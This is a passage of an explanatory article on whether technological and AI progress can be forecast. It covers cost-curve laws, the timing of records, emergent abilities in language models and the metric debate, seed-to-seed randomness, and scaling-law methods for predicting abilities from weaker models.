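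In hindcasts on 51 technologies, Lafond and colleagues also gave Wright's law the true figures for future production, which no real forecaster has. It still did only slightly better than Moore's law. Wright's law uses cumulative production, which smooths out good and bad years and so usually adds little information beyond the date. If production suddenly grew much faster, Wright's law would predict a faster fall in cost, while Moore's law would predict no change in the rate of decline. Nagy and colleagues had too few such cases to tell which would be right.

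Errors grew with the forecast horizon under every law they tested. They measured each error as a difference in logarithms, and its square root rose by about 0.025 for each year ahead. The increase can be much steeper for a single technology. Using data up to 2009, they forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two in either direction, and 2 cents in 2030, with an expected error of about a factor of five.

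The differences between technologies were about ten times larger than those between laws. Knowing how erratic a particular technology has been therefore helps a forecaster more than choosing the best law.

Breaking a cost into its parts can improve a forecast more than adding a variable. Baumgärtner and Farmer find that wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper a year since 1980, but that the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, have not fallen. If the turbine and the other costs are each $500 per kilowatt today, the total falls by 2% a year at first, and extrapolating that rate gives $549 after thirty years. But if turbines keep getting 4% cheaper a year and the other costs stay flat, the total will be $651, and it can never fall below $500. This slowdown is barely detectable in past totals, but anyone with the cost breakdown can forecast it.

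### Why records jump more than costs

In the cost studies, technology improves noisily but steadily, while AI Impacts found jumps equal to ten or more years of progress in over half of the trends it examined. Part of the difference is that a cost series usually follows the average price of a product people buy in quantity, while a record series follows the single best example in the world. One enormous ship can break the record for size but hardly changes the cost of shipping.

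A cost series also can't begin until a product is on sale, so it leaves out the moment when something impossible becomes possible. Non-stop flights across the Atlantic, for example, had no price before 1919 because no one had made the crossing non-stop. A forecaster then needs several years of prices to fit a random walk, and by that time the most abrupt step has often already happened.

The Great Eastern's lead of some 400 years also owed much to the slow growth of warships before it. On that trend, a ship needed to be only about 4% larger than expected to be ten years ahead, whereas a transistor would need to cost 148 times less than expected. Aluminium's cost also fell slowly, by about 2% a year with noise of 8%, so a ten-year jump is only 2.5 standard deviations from the forecast. Chance alone would produce one about every 160 years.

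The results differ partly because the researchers chose different kinds of cases. AI Impacts looked for technologies that people suspected of jumping, while Farmer and Lafond kept those that had steadily become cheaper. Both sets of results can be correct, so a forecaster has to decide which kind of series a question resembles. The evidence for smooth extrapolation is more relevant to the price of running a model of a given quality, which is a cost, than to the best score on an AI benchmark, which is a record set by one model.

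### Waiting for the next record

Record-breaking results also follow regular patterns. For *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) collected 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks in nine fields, from superconducting materials to Formula 1 racing. These include 385 AI tasks, with 10,439 algorithms in total. Yin and Wang put the attempts at each task in order and marked each one that beat all earlier attempts.

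If every attempt were a random draw from the same pool, the *n*th would have a 1/*n* chance of being the best so far. Records would become rarer, with seven or eight in the first 1,000 attempts and about ten in the first 10,000. If each attempt instead built on the current best and always had the same chance of beating it, records would come at a constant rate. In all nine fields, the number of records grew faster than it would with random draws but more slowly than it would with a constant chance of improvement.

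The waits between records were heavy-tailed. Most were short, but a few were so long that they contained most of the attempts. Records also came in clusters, so the longer a task had gone without one, the longer the next was likely to take.

Yin and Wang explain these patterns with a model in which people make two kinds of attempt. A solution has many components, each with its own score. In a *radical* attempt, someone starts over and draws every component at random. In an *incremental* attempt, someone takes the best existing solution and redraws one component. People keep working on that component until they improve it, then move on to one that nobody has worked on yet. Improving a new component is easy, so further records tend to follow a success quickly. If nobody has improved the current component after many tries, its best version is probably already very good, and the wait for a new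 record is likely to continue.

In the model, after *n* attempts in total and *Q* since the last record, the chance that the next *w* attempts bring no record is roughly

*n*/(*n* + *w*) × *Q*/(*Q* + *w*)

The first fraction is the chance that no radical attempt succeeds, and the second is the chance that no incremental one does. Both follow because the best of *Q* + *w* random draws has probability *Q*/(*Q* + *w*) of being among the first *Q*. The share of radical attempts cancels out, so the result is nearly the same for any mix that includes some incremental work.

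Suppose people have made 1,000 attempts at a task. The chance of a new record within the next 10 attempts is about 50% if the last record came 10 attempts ago, but about 6% if it came 200 attempts ago. Forecasters can predict how often such records occur, and they can improve the estimate by checking how recent the last one was.

This advantage does not last. If records came independently of one another, luck would largely even out, and a task with 100 expected records would typically end up within about 10 of that number. Yin and Wang found instead that the spread grows in proportion to the expected number, so a task that gets ahead or falls behind early tends to stay there. The error therefore doesn't shrink relative to progress as the horizon grows, whereas it does for the cost of transistors. Yin and Wang describe progress in records as predictable in the short run and unpredictable in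 the long run.

How often records fall also depends on whether competitors can see the best solution. In some programming contests, the organisers hid all solutions for the first two days and then published them. Contestants set about 2.3 times as many records with solutions visible as they did over the same length of time with solutions hidden. Someone forecasting the rate of new records therefore needs to know whether the leaders are publishing their methods.

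These results are weaker evidence about jumps in AI capability than they may seem. The study counts every new record equally, however large the improvement, so it does not measure discontinuities. The AI tasks also average only about 27 algorithms each, which makes the series short for detecting very long waits between records.

Yin and Wang measure time in attempts rather than years. If the total number of attempts at a task doubles every year, even random draws from a fixed pool will produce about 0.7 records a year indefinitely, although each attempt is less likely than the last to set a record. A forecaster who wants a date must therefore also predict the pace of attempts, as with the Atlantic telegraph.

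### Predicting the year of an advance

M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, tracked the capabilities of electronic components, such as the clock speed of memory chips, by calendar year, using 1.74 million listings from two distributors' catalogues. For each capability, they recorded the level that the top 1% of each year's new products reached. They counted an *advance* when this level exceeded its previous high by more than about 26%, and an *episode* when advances came in consecutive years.

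Progress in 29 hand-picked capabilities appears to come in sudden jumps separated by periods without change. Of 63 episodes, 49 (77.8%) lasted a single year. In three-year periods that began with an advance, the first year supplied an average of 79.3% of the total gain.

Rare events show this pattern even when they happen at random, though. If every year has the same independent chance *p* of an advance, a share 1 − *p* of all episodes will last one year. In the main test on a wider set of 204 capabilities, advances came in about 11% of years, which would make about 89% of episodes last one year. The hand-picked capabilities may have had a higher rate of advances, but 77.8% doesn't suggest that their episodes are unusually short. The measure also creates steps, because the highest level so far can only stay flat or rise. M'Hamdi and Jeong acknowledge this and say that establishing a punctuated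 mechanism requires comparing the data with models of smooth progress and of rare events.

They also tested whether anyone could have predicted which capabilities would advance in a given year. For each year from 2005 to 2023, they fitted a statistical model to data from earlier years only and used it to estimate each capability's probability of advancing that year. One version used four facts about each capability's history, such as how fast it had recently improved and how long ago it last advanced. The other added twenty market indicators, including competition between manufacturers and the number of new products.

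The added indicators made the forecasts worse. One way to score the models is to measure how often they gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen capability that advanced that year than to a randomly chosen one that did not. Guessing would score 50%. The larger model, which included the added indicators, scored about 4 percentage points lower than the smaller one on average and did worse in 15 of the 19 years. It was also overconfident, since advances it gave a probability between 20% and 30% happened only 10.7% of the time.

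This resembles the overfitting that Nagy and colleagues found. The earliest models learned up to 24 weights from as few as 55 past cases, and advances were rare. The added indicators did not help in a more flexible type of model either.

The Brier score shows that even the smaller model had little predictive skill. The test years had 262 advances in 2,393 cases, so forecasting a 10.9% chance every time would have scored about 0.0975.

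| Forecast | Brier score | Skill against "always 10.9%" |
|---|---|---|
| Always 10.9% | 0.0975 | 0 |
| Four facts about the capability's history | 0.0980 | −0.005 |
| The same four plus twenty market indicators | 0.1048 | −0.07 |

The comparison puts the models at a slight disadvantage, because the 10.9% figure wasn't known until the period was over. A forecaster in 2009 could only have used the frequency up to then, and just 4 of the 80 capabilities tested that year advanced. A frequency updated each year might well have scored no better than 0.0980. The smaller model's forecasts may also have contained some real information in exaggerated form, since its probabilities strayed from the average more than twice as far as the outcomes justified, measured in log odds. Still, the model showed no clear skill beyond reflecting how often advances happen.

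A result like this can arise because the available information is of little use for prediction or because the forecaster has not made full use of it. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) separates these cases by defining forecastability as the amount by which the available information reduces uncertainty about an outcome. If that amount is close to zero, even the best possible forecast will barely improve on the historical frequency, so a more complex model cannot help. If it is large, a better model can still improve a poor forecast.

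The test on electronic components shows only that these indicators, in these models, added nothing useful. M'Hamdi and Jeong had no data on prices, sales or the cost to customers of switching to a new part. They also lacked manufacturers' plans, and a company that has scheduled a much faster chip for next year can forecast that advance with some confidence.

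## Emergent abilities and the choice of measure

People who doubt that anyone can extrapolate AI progress often point to large language models, whose scores on some tasks can stay flat for a long time and then shoot up, unlike the steady cost curves of transistors or solar panels. A language model learns by predicting the next *token* (a word, part of a word, or a digit or two) in a very large collection of text. Its average error at this, called its *pretraining loss*, still falls smoothly as developers add parameters, data and training compute.

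In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, and added that nobody could have predicted it just by extrapolating from the smaller models. One example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Scores for OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations and 13 billion parameters. Scores for Google's LaMDA models did not rise until about 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters.

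Another curve shows how easily people can misread a flat line. In the Word in Context benchmark, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, trained with about 3 × 10²³ operations, did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested trying a different design at a similar size. But the flat line was also consistent with too little compute, and Google's PaLM later beat chance with about eight times as much and no such redesign.

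These curves plot scores against compute, so a steep rise does not necessarily mean that years of progress arrived at once. If the largest training run grows fourfold a year, a tenfold increase in compute takes about 20 months. An ability that goes from absent to reliable over that range will also take about 20 months to develop, provided that somebody trains and tests models along the way.

### Suddenness and unpredictability

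Under the 2022 definition, an emergent ability appears suddenly, over a narrow range of model sizes, and the size at which it appears can't be predicted from smaller models. Either of these can be true without the other. For example, the first non-stop transatlantic flight was a sudden jump in the record for crossing speed, but the growing range of aircraft showed that it was coming.

The timing of an abrupt change in a language model can also follow a simple rule. Early in training, language models develop *induction heads*, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) fits a formula for when this happens, based on the amount of text the model processes at a time. The formula matched the observed timing in six training set-ups, each run from three random starting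 points. These same runs were used to fit the formula, so the match doesn't show how well it would forecast new ones.

Large gaps in size between models can also make a rise look more sudden than it was. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) recounts an often-cited result on three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. There was no model between the last two, so the ability could have appeared all at once or grown steadily over a thirteenfold increase in size.

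A forecaster with only the first two results would have had to choose a scale for the scores. Extending a straight line against the logarithm of model size gives about 32% for the largest model if the scores are in percentage points, and about 99% if they are in log odds. The true score lies between these forecasts, so the earlier scores did give some sign of the rise, but two points are too few for a precise forecast.

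### How an all-or-nothing score hides progress

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of the jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a correct answer has ten tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

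| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the average number of mistakes falls from five to two, but the score for whole answers rises by only 11 percentage points. The next increase, from 0.8 to 0.95, adds 49 points. Someone who sees only the last column will think that little happened at first and that the ability then appeared abruptly.

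Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo link *p* to model size through a scaling law. If the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters *N*, then

Loss = (*N*/*c*)^*α*, with *α* negative

*p* = *e*^(−loss)

Score for an answer of *L* tokens = *p*^*L* = *e*^(−*L* × loss)

These formulas all describe smooth changes. A small test makes the rise look even sharper, because a very low success rate usually produces a score of zero. At *p* = 0.5, a model answers about one question in a thousand correctly, so on a test of 100 questions it has a 91% chance of getting none right.

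Tokens are not independent, as the paper acknowledges. At the opposite extreme from independence, a model gets either every token of an answer right or every token wrong. Its score for whole answers is then *p*, and the sharp bend disappears. Real models fall between the two.

### Tests of the explanation

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested this on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, giving them two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions. Under exact scoring, performance on the longer answers rose sharply with model size. When they rescored the same answers by *token edit distance*, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to correct an answer, the improvement was gradual. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance under exact scoring, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts.

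They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks and the source of many reported emergent abilities. More than 92% of the abilities that Wei marked as emergent appeared under just two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the correct text, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the correct option first. For LaMDA, whose outputs were public, they replaced the second rule with the Brier score, which takes into account the probability the model assigns to each option, and the jumps disappeared.

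The 92% is less informative than it looks unless we know what share of all BIG-Bench results use these two rules. If most tasks use them, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause. The LaMDA comparison doesn't have this problem, because only the scoring changed.

In a third test, the researchers created jumps on purpose. Small networks that compress and reconstruct images improved smoothly with size when they measured the average error. When they instead counted the images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to gain the ability suddenly. The same happened with networks that recognise handwritten characters when a network got credit only for classifying several in a row correctly.

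These results show that the scoring rule produced the jump in several well-known cases, but not that it produced every jump. Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper is more careful and says that language models may still have emergent abilities. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

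### Whether partial credit measures the ability

One objection is that people usually need the whole answer. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of 4237 + 5487, which is 9724. A model that answers 2724 may have only one token wrong, but its answer is off by 7,000. On this view, testing whether the model can add requires exact scoring, because partial credit measures only how much an answer looks like the right one.

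How much this matters depends on the task. A payment to an account number with one wrong digit is useless, while a translation with one clumsy word is nearly as good as a perfect one. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo say they know of no studies on whether people's own judgements of quality have such thresholds.

But a measure can be useful to forecasters even if users don't care about it. Partial credit can show how close a model is to getting whole answers right, much as range did for aircraft, if the forecaster knows how it relates to the full score. In the ten-token example, a 10% error in the forecast loss per token changes the predicted score by at most about 4 percentage points. So the objection is right about when an ability becomes useful, but it doesn't show that the date can't be forecast.

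### Smooth afterwards, unpredictable beforehand

A more serious difficulty is that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo smoothed the curves after the jumps. They knew which tasks had jumped and could look for a measure that showed no jump. A forecaster has to choose the measure beforehand and use it to predict when the score will rise. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers was already falling in small models whose scores were still flat, but they said this did not let them predict the model size at which the scores would rise.

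The three critics of emergence later faced the same problem. They all worked on Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues' *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), which is about why benchmark scores are hard to predict. The study covers five families of language models and a dozen well-known multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, the researchers measured how closely models' results correlated with their training compute.

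The first measure was the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer when it could write anything. On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, this measure had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. The second measure was the correct answer's probability when only the listed options are counted and their probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that high on this measure. Converting the result to a Brier score made little difference, and converting it to right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

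Multiple-choice accuracy becomes less predictable because it also depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. If the other three options have 0.2 each, the model chooses correctly. If one of them has 0.5, it chooses wrongly, even though the correct option still has 0.4. So a forecaster also has to predict how the model will divide its probability among the wrong options, which varies a lot with scale.

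The Brier score removed LaMDA's jumps in the 2023 paper, but it did not restore predictability here. A smooth curve can still be hard to forecast. But a weak correlation on single questions doesn't rule out a good forecast for a whole benchmark. Researchers have to test whether such a forecast is possible by making one from weaker models.

### Jumps that survive a change of measure

A reported jump is more convincing if it doesn't depend on one way of testing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends replacing exact scoring with a continuous measure, varying the prompts, separating easy questions from hard ones and removing worked examples from the prompt. It also suggests looking for changes inside the model that precede the visible jump. Many early cases depend on the worked examples. According to Berti and colleagues, a study of 22 tasks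 in four model families found emergent abilities on only two of the tasks once the researchers removed the examples.

Berti and colleagues list several tasks, including translation from French to English, on which scores jumped even under measures that give partial credit. The translation example is weaker evidence than it seems, because researchers usually score translations with BLEU, which counts the runs of up to four words that a translation shares with a reference. A translation that shares no run of four words can score zero even if most of its words are right. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo show in simulations that BLEU can turn a small change in the error rate into a large change in the score.

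*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) gives stronger evidence. It compares models by pretraining loss, because parameter count is a poor guide to how much a model has learned. For example, Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, which was trained on more text and better-filtered data, can beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU.

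Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 benchmarks about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems. On these, the three larger models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores climbed.

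The threshold remained when Du and colleagues replaced accuracy on MMLU and C-Eval with continuous measures. The probability of the correct answer began to rise at about the same loss. The Brier score had already been improving before that, but this was misleading. On a question with four options, a forecaster who gives each one 25% gets

(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

The models' Brier scores were no better than 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold. Before that, the scores improved only because the models became less confident in their wrong guesses.

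So the all-or-nothing score did not make performance look flat on these benchmarks. But scores climbed gradually after the threshold, so it marked more a change of rate than a jump. The threshold also makes later forecasts easier. Once developers have seen the loss at which one model's scores begin to rise, they can use a scaling law to estimate when another model trained on the same data will reach it. They can't do this for the first model, because its scores are flat until it reaches that loss.

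The figure of 2.2 doesn't carry over to other developers' models, because loss depends on the text and on how a model divides it into tokens. Loss also doesn't always determine ability. Berti and colleagues cite two models that predicted text equally well but differed greatly in what they could do. They also describe experiments by Gu and others, who mixed a small set of invented biographies into ordinary web text. When the biographies made up less than a certain share of the text, a model memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. The threshold also appeared in the loss, so exact scoring did not create it.

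### When the same training run gives different results

Nearly all scaling curves are based on a single model of each size. Each training run has a *random seed*, a number that determines the model's initial parameters and the order of its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, first released in 2025 and revised in 2026, Zhao, Qin and colleagues asked what would happen if they trained the same model many times and changed only the seed.

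They began by training 200 small models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit sums. At many sizes the results split into two groups, with some models solving most of the longer sums and others almost none. As the models got bigger, the most common score jumped from near zero to a high value, but the share of successful models and the average score rose gradually over most of the range.

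To test natural language, the researchers used Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Training many models from scratch would have cost too much, so they reset the last attention layer and the output layer of a trained model to random values and continued training. They repeated this with 80 seeds for each mixture of news articles and MMLU-style questions.

| Version of Qwen2.5 | Share of MMLU-style training data | MMLU results across 80 seeds |
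|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 5% | Most near 0% |
| 0.5 billion parameters | 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| 0.5 billion parameters | Over 20% | All around 25% or above |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 10% | All around 25% or above |

Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so a model near 0% has not learned to answer with one of the four options. Success in this experiment therefore mostly means learning the format, with some recovery of knowledge. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of accuracy, and according to a statistical test, a single group would produce such a split by chance less than 0.1% of the time. The models' loss on their training text formed one smooth group, with no sign of the split.

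A gradual change in the odds can therefore look like a sharp threshold. Suppose models of five increasing sizes have a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of learning a skill, and a researcher trains one of each. About 68% of the time, the results will show a single clean jump from failure to success. The chance of a clean jump is about 25% just before the middle size, 25% just after it, and 8% at each end of the range. Another 31% of the time, a larger model will fail where a smaller one succeeded. Two laboratories could each find a clean jump at a different size, even though the odds rise gradually across all five sizes.

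Of the four verdicts, this best supports *forecastable as a rate*. In the example, a forecaster who knew the five probabilities would have an average Brier score of 0.144, compared with 0.25 for one who knew only that half of all runs succeed. The better-informed forecaster has a skill of 0.42, but still can't predict whether the next run at the middle size will succeed. The seed largely determines the outcome before training begins, but nobody knows how to predict the outcome from the seed without doing the training.

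Zhao and colleagues' results still show some thresholds. On addition, models with too few layers never managed the longer sums, and successful runs appeared abruptly once the models had enough. But these first successes came at a smaller size than the one at which most runs succeeded. Larger models also weren't always more likely to succeed. On a counting task, making the models wider reduced the share of successful runs over part of the range before increasing it again.

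### Evidence from larger models and complete training runs

These experiments used toy models and partly reset models, so they don't show whether luck also plays a part in ordinary training. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied the Pythia models, a public series trained from scratch on ordinary text. They had ten complete runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. Some runs at the smaller sizes never learned it, while all ten did at both 160 and 410 million parameters. When the models learned the task varied randomly between runs, but larger models learned it earlier on average.

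In these runs a continuous measure would have given little warning. The probability a model assigned to the correct token stayed very low and then shot up between one saved version of the model and the next. Baherwani and colleagues traced the change to the model's *attention heads*, the components that control which earlier tokens affect a prediction. Copying the patterns of 16 heads from the version just after the jump into the version just before it produced most of the improvement.

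Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell would give such internal evidence more weight than any curve of scores. They argue that an ability is emergent in the scientific sense only if the system has reorganised itself in a way that allows a simpler description of its behaviour. Whether anyone could have forecast the ability is a separate question. Induction heads, for example, are a reorganisation of this kind, yet their timing follows a formula.

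Luck also affects much larger models, at least on some tests. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tracked OLMo3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, through its training. In one test, the prompt contained simple sums with the answers 1, 2 and 3, followed by a sum whose answer was not 4. The model solved 81% of these problems after 2.17 trillion tokens, none after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. It had switched from doing the sums to continuing the pattern by answering 4, and then back. The probabilities of the right and wrong answers also swung, so exact scoring did not cause the swings.

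Wen and colleagues designed their tests to elicit shortcuts from models, and the same model's scores on ten ordinary benchmarks were stable. But the swings can matter outside the tests. The researchers picked a version of the model trained on 4.5 trillion tokens that did well on their tests and one trained on 4.9 trillion that did badly, and gave both the same further training in mathematics. The earlier version then scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. A forecast based on the amount of training would have ranked the later version higher.

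Average scores vary much less. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model that differed only in their seed and averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 over a set of benchmarks. One would expect this if only a few abilities at a time depended on luck. Suppose a benchmark gives equal weight to 100 skills, and ten of them each have an independent 50% chance of appearing. The total score then has a standard deviation of only 1.6 percentage points. A forecaster can therefore be confident about a broad average and have almost no idea whether the model will have a particular skill.

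Estimating the probability that a model will acquire a particular skill takes many training runs. If seven out of ten runs succeed, the standard error is still about 14 percentage points. Developers can repeat the training of small models, but they can hardly train their largest model ten times to see how often the skill appears. They would have to infer the probability from smaller models, for which it may be close to zero.

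## Predicting an ability from models that lack it

Developers usually predict what a very large model will be able to do by training smaller ones and extrapolating from their scores. If the smaller models all score zero, very different curves fit the results equally well.

Suppose three models, trained with 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations, each fail all 256 problems on a test. Forecasters often assume an S-shaped curve, on which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the log odds of a right answer, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If the log odds are −8 at 10²⁰ operations and rise by 2 with each tenfold increase, a model trained with 10²³ operations will score 12%. If they are −9 and rise by 6, it will score almost 100%. On either curve, the 10²⁰ model solves fewer than one problem in 2,000, so a forecaster can't tell from its score of zero which curve is right.

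Researchers have therefore looked for other measurements that do differ between weak models and that are related to the score they want to predict.

### The GPT-4 forecast

The best-known advance forecast of an ability is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI registered forecasts of how it would do on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. The forecasts came from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and used the formula

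−(average log pass rate) = *α* × *C*^(−*k*)

The pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed, *C* is training compute, and *α* and *k* are constants fitted to the smaller models. If each tenfold increase in compute cuts the negative logarithm of the pass rate by a third, a pass rate of 1% rises to about 5% after the first increase, 13% after the second, and 26% after the third.

OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were nearly as good. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than forecast.

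This was a real forecast over a very large increase in compute, but the smaller models already had some of the ability it concerned. The formula cannot use a problem that a model never solves, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. OpenAI fitted it only to problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in many attempts.

The report also describes a task on which extrapolation would have failed. In Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge whether a bet was worth taking. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the prompt first shows examples in which good bets won and bad bets lost, then asks about a bet whose outcome doesn't match its odds. For instance, someone takes a bet with a 5% chance of winning $100 and a 95% chance of losing $50, and wins. The right answer is that the bet was a mistake, but the examples suggest judging by the outcome. Larger models had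 done worse than smaller ones on this task until GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI reports no registered forecast for the task, so no published prediction is known to have failed.

OpenAI planned to register forecasts for more abilities before later training runs and hoped other developers would do the same. One later example is Delphi, an open series of *base models*, which are trained only to predict text. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, the developers used 300 times less compute to forecast the largest model's loss, and their registered forecast was accurate to within 0.2%. But loss is easier to forecast than benchmark scores.

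In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues tested a version of OpenAI's formula on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Their version averages the pass rates before taking the logarithm, so the result is still defined when a few problems go unsolved. They tried to predict the score of the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, from progressively smaller ones. The forecasts were reliable only if the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. Allowing 10,000 attempts per problem gave weak models many more chances to succeed, but the fit then had to include models closer to the target, with at least about a thirtieth of its compute.

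### Other scores and extra training

A model that fails a hard test may still do well on easier ones. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used this to build forecasts from models that other people had already trained. They collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on standard benchmarks, and found that a single number per model captured nearly 80% of the variation. Three numbers captured about 97%. With one such number, *S*, the method has two steps:

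*S* = *c* + *d* × log(compute)

Log odds of success on the hard task = *a* + *b* × *S*

Each family has its own *c* and *d*, because some developers get more ability out of the same compute. The second equation is the same for every family, so a forecaster can fit it to all the models at once. Models from other families then fill the gaps between the model sizes in any one family.

Ruan and colleagues used only models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to predict how several supposedly emergent abilities would develop in stronger models. They also used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict GPT-4's performance on multi-step agent tasks. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute, so the GPT-4 forecast had to start from the model's own scores on simpler tests. Someone forecasting before GPT-4 existed would have had to predict those scores first. The method also needs at least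 some of the weaker models to succeed at the hard task, because otherwise there is no data to fit the equation that links simpler test scores to performance on that task.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) later tested how long such relationships last. The researchers estimated the score that 98% of post-trained models with a given amount of pretraining compute fall below. *Post-training* is the further training that turns a base model into a useful assistant. They fitted the curve to one period's models and tested it on those of the next few months. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%. On hard mathematics problems, more new models beat the curve than expected, because developers kept getting better results from the same compute. The test covered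 only amounts of compute that appeared in both periods, so it doesn't show how far the curves extrapolate to other amounts.

Another approach is to give weak models some extra training on the task, known as *finetuning*. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues found that this makes an ability appear in smaller models than it otherwise would. They finetuned models on varying amounts of task data, fitted a curve to the results, and used it to estimate when the ability would appear without finetuning. In some cases they could predict whether models with up to four times as much compute would have it. The method requires training examples and many extra training runs, but the basic idea of making a task easier by a controlled amount and then estimating what would happen without the help has proved useful.

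### Hinted scaling laws

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea without extra training. The method gives a model varying amounts of the solution. This turns one test into a series of easier ones, indexed by a hint level *H* that is zero for the original test.

The researchers tried three kinds of hint. *Truncation* gives the model the first part of a worked solution. *Masking* gives it the whole solution with a random share of the words blanked out. In both cases, the researchers removed the final answer so that the model couldn't copy it. The third kind, *logit mixing*, uses a stronger model as a teacher. A language model gives every possible next token a number, called a logit, before choosing one. Logit mixing adds *H* times the teacher's logits to the weak model's logits, so a higher *H* moves the weak model's choices closer to the teacher's.

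Scores rose smoothly with the hint level, even for models that scored almost nothing without help. A bigger hint also had much the same effect as a bigger model, so the researchers fitted one curve to both:

Score = max(*F*, *L* + (*A* − *L*) × *σ*(*β*₁*C* + *β*₂*H* + *β*₃))

Here *C* is the logarithm of compute or of the number of parameters, and *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)) is the S-shaped curve. *A* and *L* are the curve's upper and lower limits. Scores stay flat at the floor *F* until the curve rises above it. To forecast a larger model's score on the original test, one enters its size and sets *H* to zero.

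The three models that failed all 256 problems show why this helps. Suppose *F* and *L* are 0, *A* is 1, each tenfold increase in compute adds 2 to the log odds, and a full hint adds 10.

| Training compute | No hint | *H* = 0.5 | *H* = 0.8 | *H* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ operations | 0.0006% | 0.1% | 2% | 12% |
| 10¹⁹ operations | 0.005% | 0.7% | 12% | 50% |
| 10²⁰ operations | 0.03% | 5% | 50% | 88% |

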